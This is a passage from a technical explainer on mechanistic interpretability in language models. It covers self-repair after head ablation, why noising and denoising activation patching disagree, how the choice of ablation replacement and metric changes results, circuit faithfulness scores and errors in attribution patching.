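Self-repair might differ in models larger than GPT-2 small. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on the two-names task. In each model, they disabled enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They chose these heads using 1,000 prompts and measured the results on 2,000 new ones.

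They also ran the preemption test. In one condition, they froze the main backup heads at their outputs from the original run. In another, they also froze the copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. The table gives the fall in the logit difference, so a negative number means the model did better than before.

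| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall with later heads free to respond | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and copy suppression frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
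| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model would have done slightly better without these heads, but that doesn't mean they were idle. When the heads that respond to their removal are frozen, disabling the original heads causes a loss of 0.73 logits, nearly all of what they had directly contributed.

In the three largest models, most of the damage remains. At 12 billion parameters, the rest of the network makes up for only about a third of the loss. One reason is that larger models have less copy suppression to release. In ordinary runs, copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. The backups still matter at 12 billion parameters, since freezing them increases the loss by 0.30 logits. Yet the net response of all the remaining attention heads outside the copy-suppression group is only 0.07. Some heads may help while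 others get worse, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

Freezing also biases the result. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it more than triples the loss, to twice the disabled heads' direct contribution. The frozen copy-suppression heads keep subtracting from a signal that is no longer there, and the altered activations have further effects downstream. The frozen run therefore shows that the disabled heads mattered, but it doesn't accurately measure how much.

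Gupta and colleagues also found that self-repair weakened with size in OPT, another model family. It is still premature to conclude that self-repair fades as models grow, partly because even the 12-billion-parameter model is small next to the leading models of 2026. The task and the choice of component probably matter too. The 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect* restored about 70% of the loss when whole middle layers were ablated on factual prompts, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored about a third when selected heads were disabled on sentences with two names.

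Whether a component gets credit for a behaviour depends on why someone is asking. A developer who plans to delete a component to stop an unwanted behaviour needs to know what the model would do without it, and self-repair is a good reason to expect the behaviour to continue. An investigator who wants to know how the model produced a particular answer needs to know what each component contributed in that run, and a component may still have contributed even if deleting it doesn't change the answer.

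### Does repair happen without an ablation?

A model never encounters an ablation in ordinary use, so a mechanism that exists only to compensate for one would seem to waste parameters. *The Hydra Effect* speculates that training itself might occasionally break components, which would favor robustness even without dropout. Another possibility is that the later components do something useful in ordinary runs and ablations merely expose it.

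Rushing and Nanda explore this second idea, which they call *iterative inference*. On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final output, and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can move names, and a later one does so if no earlier head already has. In support of this, they found that the supposed backup heads move names in more general text, with nothing ablated. The backup heads also began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But other heads, such as induction heads and previous token heads, don't seem to have substitutes, so the hypothesis can't describe everything in the model.

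Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide more detailed evidence in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They turned this signal down in steps instead of just deleting it. Each step has a number $\lambda$, which is 1 at the neuron's original value, −1 at its value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between.

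At each step, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. A true reserve would do nothing until the signal had nearly gone and then switch on. What they found was close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the component's contribution at the halfway point and $\gamma$ measures how strongly it responds to the signal. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, which looks like repair when somebody ablates the neuron. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

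This suggests that we can learn something about ordinary runs from self-repair. The neuron's values for $\lambda$ from $-1$ to 1 lie between two values it takes on natural statements. If a natural prompt produces a weaker signal, the later components should respond as they do when an experimenter weakens it. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in the two-names task, where seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads they could test each followed a line with a negative slope. On this account, the later components already counteract the signal in ordinary runs, and ablation reveals this effect rather than activating a backup.

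The evidence for the straight line is limited. The four larger models performed only one true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, so their count of 52 counterweights isn't representative. They also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, so their results on LayerNorm differ from Rushing and Nanda's. But the experiments also differ. Removing a head's output usually reduces the residual stream's norm, while swapping one neuron's value for its value on a nearly identical statement may not.

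Self-repair also matters when developers alter a model for practical reasons. Rounding weights to 4-bit numbers is a common way to make models cheaper to run. Gupta and colleagues applied a deliberately crude version of this to ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With better rounding, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily in between. A developer who tested such rounding only on a small model could easily underestimate the damage to a large one.

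A run with rounding or a turned-down neuron still differs somewhat from an unaltered one. A more direct check, with no ablation, would be to collect ordinary prompts on which the name movers happen to contribute little and see whether the later heads contribute more. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, they should.

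## Why patching in opposite directions gives different answers

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising often don't give mirrored results, even though both exchange the same activation between the same two prompts. They use two logic gates to show why.

### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose components A and B both feed into component C, and only C directly affects the output. Each component has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In an AND gate, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In an OR gate, C is 1 if at least one of them is.

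| Run | A | B | C in an AND gate | C in an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND gate, noising A breaks the behaviour because C falls from 1 to 0. Denoising A has no effect because B is still corrupted, which keeps C at 0. In the OR gate, noising A has no effect because B keeps C at 1, while denoising A alone restores the behaviour. The same is true of B, so a researcher who patches one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate by noising and neither by denoising, and the reverse for an OR gate. The researcher finds C in both gates with either method.

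Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate. These results depend on B's value, because noising tests whether A is necessary while B has its clean value, and denoising tests whether A is sufficient while B has its corrupted value. If B were already corrupted, A would be necessary in the OR gate too, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR gates.

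They also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head isn't enough, because the word at the second position is still random. Restoring the neuron is enough, because its clean value already reflects everything the earlier parts of the network did on the clean prompt. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that the needed information passes through a component, but that component may have contributed very little to computing it.

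The choice of direction can also change which part of a large model appears important. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the denoising scores were highest for the residual stream in layers 17 to 22, while the noising scores pointed to layers 26 to 35.

Methods that search for circuits automatically mostly rely on noising, so they can miss inputs to an OR gate. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a one-layer transformer whose two heads, with outputs $x$ and $y$, form an OR gate through the formula $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x - y)$. Their method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and discards those whose removal makes no difference. It discarded the first head it tested, because the other kept the output at 1, and then kept the second, which had become necessary.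 The two heads are equivalent, so which one ended up in the circuit depended only on the order of the search.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching in both directions and comparing the results. If only noising finds a connection, they assign it to an AND gate. If only denoising finds it, they assign it to an OR gate. If both do, they assign it to what they call an ADDER gate, whose inputs add up. They tried this on the two-names task in GPT-2 small and checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. In OR gates, removing one did little, and in ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The inputs to an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, whereas AND gates typically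 combined heads with different functions.

The labels depend partly on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers roughly equal and found that this reduced the mislabelling to an acceptable level. They admit that their more complete circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than ordinary ones, so the main benefit is understanding how the parts combine.

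### Four runs and an interaction term

Real heads shift the logits by degrees, and some push them the wrong way, so they rarely fit a gate exactly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a more general account. It comes from mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, $M$ the component and $Y$ the score, such as the logit difference. There are four runs to compare:

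| Run | Prompt | Component's value comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean prompt | $Y(a)$ |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted prompt | $Y(a')$ |
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted prompt | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean prompt | $Y(a', M(a))$ |

Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*,

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'),$$

and noising measures the *natural indirect effect*,

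$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')).$$

Both compare the component's clean value with its corrupted value. They differ in what the rest of the network is processing at the time.

The *interaction effect*, INT, is what remains of the total difference between the clean and corrupted runs after we subtract two separate effects: that of changing only the component, and that of changing everything except the component. Written out, this is

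$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

If we add the PIE to this, $Y(a', M(a))$ and $Y(a')$ both cancel, leaving $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$. That is the NIE, so

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

For an input of the AND gate, the PIE is 0, the interaction is 1 and the NIE is 1. For an input of the OR gate, the PIE is 1, the interaction is −1 and the NIE is 0. When the inputs' effects add up, the interaction is 0 and patching in either direction gives the same answer.

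*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a medical example by Pearl and Mackenzie that works like an AND gate. A drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins help without the other, so the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero, and the whole benefit comes from their interaction.

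Papers define "natural indirect effect" differently. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) considers a drug that causes headaches, so that patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the effect through aspirin, one would withhold the drug but give patients as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Everything except the intermediate step stays at its baseline, so Pearl's natural indirect effect corresponds to denoising. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the one that corresponds to noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because noising is more common.

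In Pearl's terms, noising measures the indirect effect of the reverse change, from clean to corrupted, with the sign flipped. In a linear model, the two changes have equal and opposite effects, so the direction of patching doesn't matter. Transformers are nonlinear, so the two directions can give different answers.

### How the residual stream creates interactions

Information from the prompt can always get around a component such as a head, because the residual stream also carries the output of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the component's *bypass*. A patch changes the head's output but leaves the bypass as it was.

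Let $h$ and $r$ be the contributions of the head and its bypass on the clean prompt, and $h'$ and $r'$ their contributions on the corrupted one. Later layers receive $r + h$ in the clean run, $r' + h'$ in the corrupted run, $r + h'$ under noising and $r' + h$ under denoising. Attention, MLP layers and LayerNorm are nonlinear, so the amount the head adds to the score can depend on what the bypass carries.

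Suppose the stream is a single number, $r + h$, and the score is its square. Let $r = 2$ and $h = 1$ on the clean prompt, and let both be 0 on the corrupted one. The score is 9 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run, 4 under noising and 1 under denoising. The noising effect is 9 − 4 = 5, and the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The head's output changes by 1 in both experiments. The difference of 4 between the effects comes from the interaction between $r$ and $h$.

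Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version,

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component and its bypass between the two prompts. $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which measures its curvature, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the simple case, this is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The interaction vanishes if the component or its bypass doesn't change between the prompts, or if the later layers are linear over the relevant range. It also vanishes if the two changes affect the score in nonlinear ways that simply add up. When the prompts are very similar, both changes are small and so, usually, is the interaction.

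Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs by a tool called Tracr, because they know exactly how these transformers work. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, which leaves little room for interactions. In 99 of the 129 programs in one benchmark, the interaction was practically zero for every component and prompt pair. A method can therefore do well on most of this benchmark without being tested on the interactions that make noising and denoising give different results in a trained model.

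Denoising can give a different result from deleting a component, even without any interaction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses an idealised model in which a patch adds the difference between a component's values on two inputs, whereas an ablation removes its current value. If the component's value is 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, patching the corrupted run adds 4, while deleting the component from that run subtracts 1. The patch may therefore be enough to reverse a decision when the deletion isn't.

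### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the two-names task. They used the 1,000 prompt pairs described in the previous section, in which the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names. The table shows six heads, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (PIE) | Interaction | Noising effect (NIE) |
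|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Inserting head 9.9's clean output into a run about unrelated people raises the preference for "Mary" over "John" by 2.575 logits, more than any other head's output does. Replacing that output in the clean run lowers the preference by only 0.294 logits. Part of the 2.281-logit gap is presumably due to self-repair, in which later components compensate for the lost output.

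Head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern. It steers attention away from a repeated name, which can hardly raise the logit for "Mary" on a corrupted prompt, because the name movers have no "Mary" to attend to there. Noising the head on the clean prompt has an effect of 1.214 logits, the largest of all the noising effects.

Only four heads appear in the top ten of both rankings. Noising tends to rank the heads that identify which name to avoid higher, while denoising gives higher ranks to those that write the answer. If a researcher kept the top 26 heads from each ranking, to match the size of the circuit, the noising set would include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, but the denoising set would include only one, head 5.5. All nine help to detect a repeated name, and the corrupted prompts have no repeated name.

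Noising underrates other heads. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Name mover 9.6 drops from 2nd to 142nd.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the two directions across all heads to see how general the disagreement is. A correlation of 1 means that both directions rank the heads in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

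| Model | Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | Two names, swapped in the corrupted prompt | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small | Gender bias | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 small | Choosing an end year later than the start year | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | Two names, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | Two names, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt | 0.15 |
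| GPT-2 XL | Choosing an end year later than the start year | 0.10 |

The two directions nearly agree in the subject-verb task, which fits the theory, because the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The very low figures for the larger models may overstate the disagreement, since a rank correlation gives every head equal weight and some of the changes in rank may be among heads that hardly affect the answer.

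Choosing very similar prompts doesn't fully solve the problem either. When only the names are swapped, the two patching directions rank the heads nearly the same, but both miss heads that the circuit uses. Noising, for example, leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26.

The sign of a head's interaction term is not a reliable way to sort heads into AND gates (positive) and OR gates (negative), because the term combines the head's relations with everything else in the network. The induction heads and the negative name movers all have positive interactions. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halves both the help that induction head 5.5 gives and the harm that negative name mover 10.7 does. Three of the backup heads have negative interactions, as heads in an OR gate would, but ablating the name movers barely changes those backup heads' effects. A researcher has to patch components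 together to find out which ones interact.

### When ablating more heads does less damage

For two groups of components, A and B, the loss from ablating both is

$$\text{loss}(A, B) = \text{loss}(A) + \text{loss}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B),$$

where the last term is the *cross-interaction*. In an AND gate, ablating either input costs 1 and ablating both still costs only 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. In an OR gate, ablating either input costs nothing but ablating both costs 1, so it is +1. These signs are the reverse of those for INT. An input to an AND gate does more when the other input is working, which makes INT positive, but for the same reason the second ablation has nothing left to damage.

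Ablating the 26 heads of the two-names circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads lowers it less than ablating the circuit does on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result isn't an accident of averaging.

The cross-interaction accounts for the difference. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, and the cross-interaction between these heads and the circuit is −2.52. Adding 4.75, 1.44 and −2.52 gives 3.67, which matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding. The other heads therefore raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 (1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08) when the circuit is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference.

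If every head takes its output from a prompt about other people, little information about Mary or John can reach the end of the sentence, so the preference between them should be near zero. The loss should be close to the model's original preference, which averaged 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' data. A loss of 4.75 from a similar starting point means that the model now prefers "John". The heads outside the circuit still process a sentence in which John appears twice, and presumably the circuit normally outweighs their push towards that name.

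The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness ablates everything outside it and measures how much performance remains. The loss in this test is the noising effect of the outside heads, here 1.44 logits. This figure applies only while the circuit is intact, so it doesn't show how those heads would behave if the circuit were disabled.

Single-head scores are an even poorer guide to the effect of a group of heads. The separate noising effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66 logits, but ablating all 26 together has an effect of 4.75 logits. The difference of −0.91 is the sum of the interactions within all of the roughly 67 million groups of two or more of these heads. One extra run per prompt gives this sum, but measuring every interaction separately would take far too many runs.

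### Which counterfactual each direction answers

Patching in either direction shows exactly what the model would have output on a logged run if an activation had been set to a particular value. The logged run is the corrupted one in denoising and the clean one in noising.

Noising is therefore the better way to test whether the model would still have answered "Mary" if a head had carried other information, because it patches the clean run, which produced "Mary". Denoising tests whether the head's output could produce that preference in a run that otherwise lacks it. For head 9.9, the denoising figure is almost nine times the noising figure. A sentence such as "head 9.9 contributes 2.6 logits to the answer" is therefore incomplete unless it also states which run was patched.

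Neither the denoising effect nor the noising effect is the component's share of the result. The AND gate's total effect is 1, but the denoising effects of its two inputs add up to 0 and their noising effects add up to 2. Dividing the interaction equally would give each input ½ and head 9.9 about 1.43 logits, but this is a rule for sharing credit and doesn't correspond to any patched run.

The averages also don't show how much the effects varied between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than its mean.

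Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as a finding instead of trying to remove it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who compare two kinds of damage in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Acid reflux inflames the gullet, which can lead to cancer, but in their simplified example the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation is dangerous only while the reflux continues, so its effect is an interaction. Radiation can permanently damage the reproductive organs, and the resulting infertility doesn't depend on further exposure. In a network, a large interaction is similarly a sign that a component's effect may not carry over to a prompt that puts the other components in a different state. A researcher who has already patched in one direction can measure the interaction with only one more patched run per component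 and prompt.

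## How results change with the replacement value, the metric and the search method

The question "What would the model have done without this component?" has no answer until researchers specify what replaces the component, and they use at least five kinds of replacement.

A made-up example shows how far apart these can be. A component outputs one number, $h$, and the later layers turn it into a logit difference of $h^2/10$. Two prompts, A and B, are equally common. On A, $h$ is 7 and the logit difference is 4.9. On B, $h$ is 1 and the logit difference is 0.1. Suppose we want to know what the model would have output on prompt A without the component.

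| Replacement | Value passed on | Logit difference | Fall from 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 4 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Resampled from prompt B | 1 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Optimal constant | 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation 3) | 7 plus noise | 5.8 on average | −0.9 |

The optimal constant is the single value that keeps the outputs on both prompts closest to the originals, measured here by squared error. Noise makes the component look harmful because positive noise raises the score more than negative noise lowers it.

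Each method makes an assumption about how to represent missing information. Zero ablation assumes that later layers treat zero as a missing value, which is reasonable if training used dropout, but otherwise zero is just another value. Mean ablation assumes that the average carries no information about the prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the mean is the best single guess when the later computation is linear in the component, but here the later layers square it. Resampling assumes that a value from another prompt can stand in for missing information, although that value carries information about the other prompt. Adding noise assumes that the noise hides the signal without acting as a signal itself.

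### Losing information or receiving false information

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which takes "without the component" to mean that the component's output is replaced with a single value for every prompt. They use gradient descent to find the most favourable such value. They want to separate two kinds of damage that a replacement can do: *deletion*, which removes information the model needed, and *spoofing*, which gives it false information.

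They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information disappears, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite. A paper could describe either experiment as removing the component.

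No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. A randomly drawn replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, and a mixture can't have a lower average loss than the best constant in it. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation comes from spoofing. They compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the two-names task, measuring how far each ablation moved the model's output probabilities:

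| Replacement | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with noising |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample from any prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The shares in the middle column can't exceed 100% unless the optimisation is imperfect, so their size is more informative than the fact that they fall below 100%. For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation would disappear with a better constant. The last column compares each ranking of components with the ranking from noising, where the replacement comes from the same sentence with unrelated names. The method doesn't guarantee a high correlation between these rankings, so a high correlation is better evidence that the optimal constant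 measures something other methods are also meant to measure.

Li and Janson found further support in the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand. With the other replacements they tested, automatic searches found smaller circuits whose loss was 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. If the careful manual analysis did capture the important components, the other replacements raised the circuit's loss by introducing false information from the parts outside it.

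Still, the optimal constant shows how well the model could have done without the component's information, which isn't quite what it would have done. Li and Janson acknowledge that fitting the constant might bring in mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The fitted constant also doesn't have to be a value that the component would actually output. In the example above, −5 works as well as 5, though the component never outputs a negative number.

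### Noise or another name

Zhang and Nanda had already noticed the problem with noise in 2023, when they compared two ways to corrupt a prompt: adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, and replacing those words with similar ones. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was only between a fifth and half as high when they replaced the words instead, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing words gave the sharper result.

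In the two-names task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Word replacement gives the same pattern with the names swapped, while noise splits their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after word replacement but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although it helps by signalling the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike any in training, and they recommend replacing words where possible.

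The results also depend on which words are corrupted. Corrupting only the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers. Changing "Mary" and the first "John" to other names revealed all three in almost every variant of the experiment. Changing only the second "John" keeps both names available and alters which one the model should choose, whereas changing the other two words alters the names that the name movers have to copy.

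### What counts as a change in the output

Even with the prompts and the replacement fixed, the result depends on what the researcher measures. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP layers at different tokens in the factual prompts. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when they measured the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. The probability results therefore give much stronger support to the idea that the model retrieves facts at the end of the subject's name.

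Patching measured by probability can also miss a component that works against the right answer. In the corrupted run of the two-names task, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of two standard deviations put the lower threshold for detecting a head at −0.027, so negative name mover 11.10, which scored −0.022, went undetected. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and both negative name movers went undetected. Patching measured by logit difference, which has no such floor, detected both.

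A third choice is to compare the whole distribution over next tokens with the original, usually by KL divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical. A component that changes the model's predictions without making them better or worse matters if the aim is to reproduce this model, but not if the aim is to explain why the model succeeds at the task. Both aims are reasonable, and they can lead to different circuits.

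### One circuit with many scores

Wang and colleagues reported a *faithfulness* score of 87% for their circuit. A score above 100% means the circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model does, and a negative score means it ranks the wrong name higher.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. They list six choices that define such a test:

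- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole nodes, single connections or entire paths
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same choices throughout.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes the input to only one of them. Wang and colleagues specified connections in their circuit but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. The median was well over 100% when they used mean values and the token positions that the circuit specifies. This result is awkward because that test best matched the original hypothesis. Presumably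 some of the omitted connections normally reduce the preference for "Mary". Resampled values gave lower scores than means, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

The same results can give different scores depending on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages instead, they got much higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits.

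These conflicting results may be correct answers to different questions rather than errors. Miller and colleagues make a strong case for this with a tiny transformer compiled by Tracr. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", which requires each character's position. One connection carries the positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with identical information, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods that relied on resampling had seemed to fail on this model only because they were scored against a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation. All three found the circuit perfectly when the reference matched their replacement values.

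Likewise, in the two-name task, zero ablation can reveal the parts that lead the model to predict a name, whereas replacing activations with Wang and colleagues' averages isolates the parts that determine which name it predicts. A researcher who reports only "the circuit for this task" hasn't said which of these functions the circuit is supposed to perform.

The second reading doesn't explain every discrepancy, however. Miller and colleagues also found that faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. Researchers who use few prompts are asking the same question with a worse estimate of the average, which may carry over details of those prompts.

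### When an approximation misses its target

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive when the components are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Many researchers use *attribution patching* instead, which estimates the effects of all components from a single backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. If patching changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, the estimated change in the score $M$ is

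$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

This assumes that the output changes in a straight line, with the slope at the current activation. In the example with $h^2/10$, the slope is $h/5$. If we start on prompt B, where $h = 1$, and patch in the value 7 from prompt A, the slope is 0.2 and the activation changes by 6, so the estimated effect is 1.2. The true effect is 4.9 − 0.1 = 4.8, four times as large. Starting on prompt A and patching in the value 1 from prompt B overestimates the size of the effect, giving −8.4 when the true value is −4.8.

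Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into a curvature term and a remainder:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In the example, the curvature term is ½ × 0.2 × 36 = 3.6 and there is no remainder, so adding it corrects both estimates exactly. For real networks, Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patch. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it, so a correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse.

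In a comparison of attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In the two-names task with GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of previous token head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The curvature correction moved it up to 12th.

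Adding the curvature term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. In the exception, the two-names task with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the patch moved the activations so far that the correction overshot, and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. With five steps, the error for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same task fell from 20% to 4%, but on factual prompts it fell only from 53% to 49%.

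A curvature term that is large relative to the first estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be inaccurate. On the smaller Pythia model, Zhang and Wang's recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. About two thirds of the estimates it flagged were acceptable, so a flag is a reason to run the exact patch rather than to discard the component.

These discrepancies are errors because attribution patching estimates the result of a particular experiment, and anyone can run that experiment to see how far off the estimate was.

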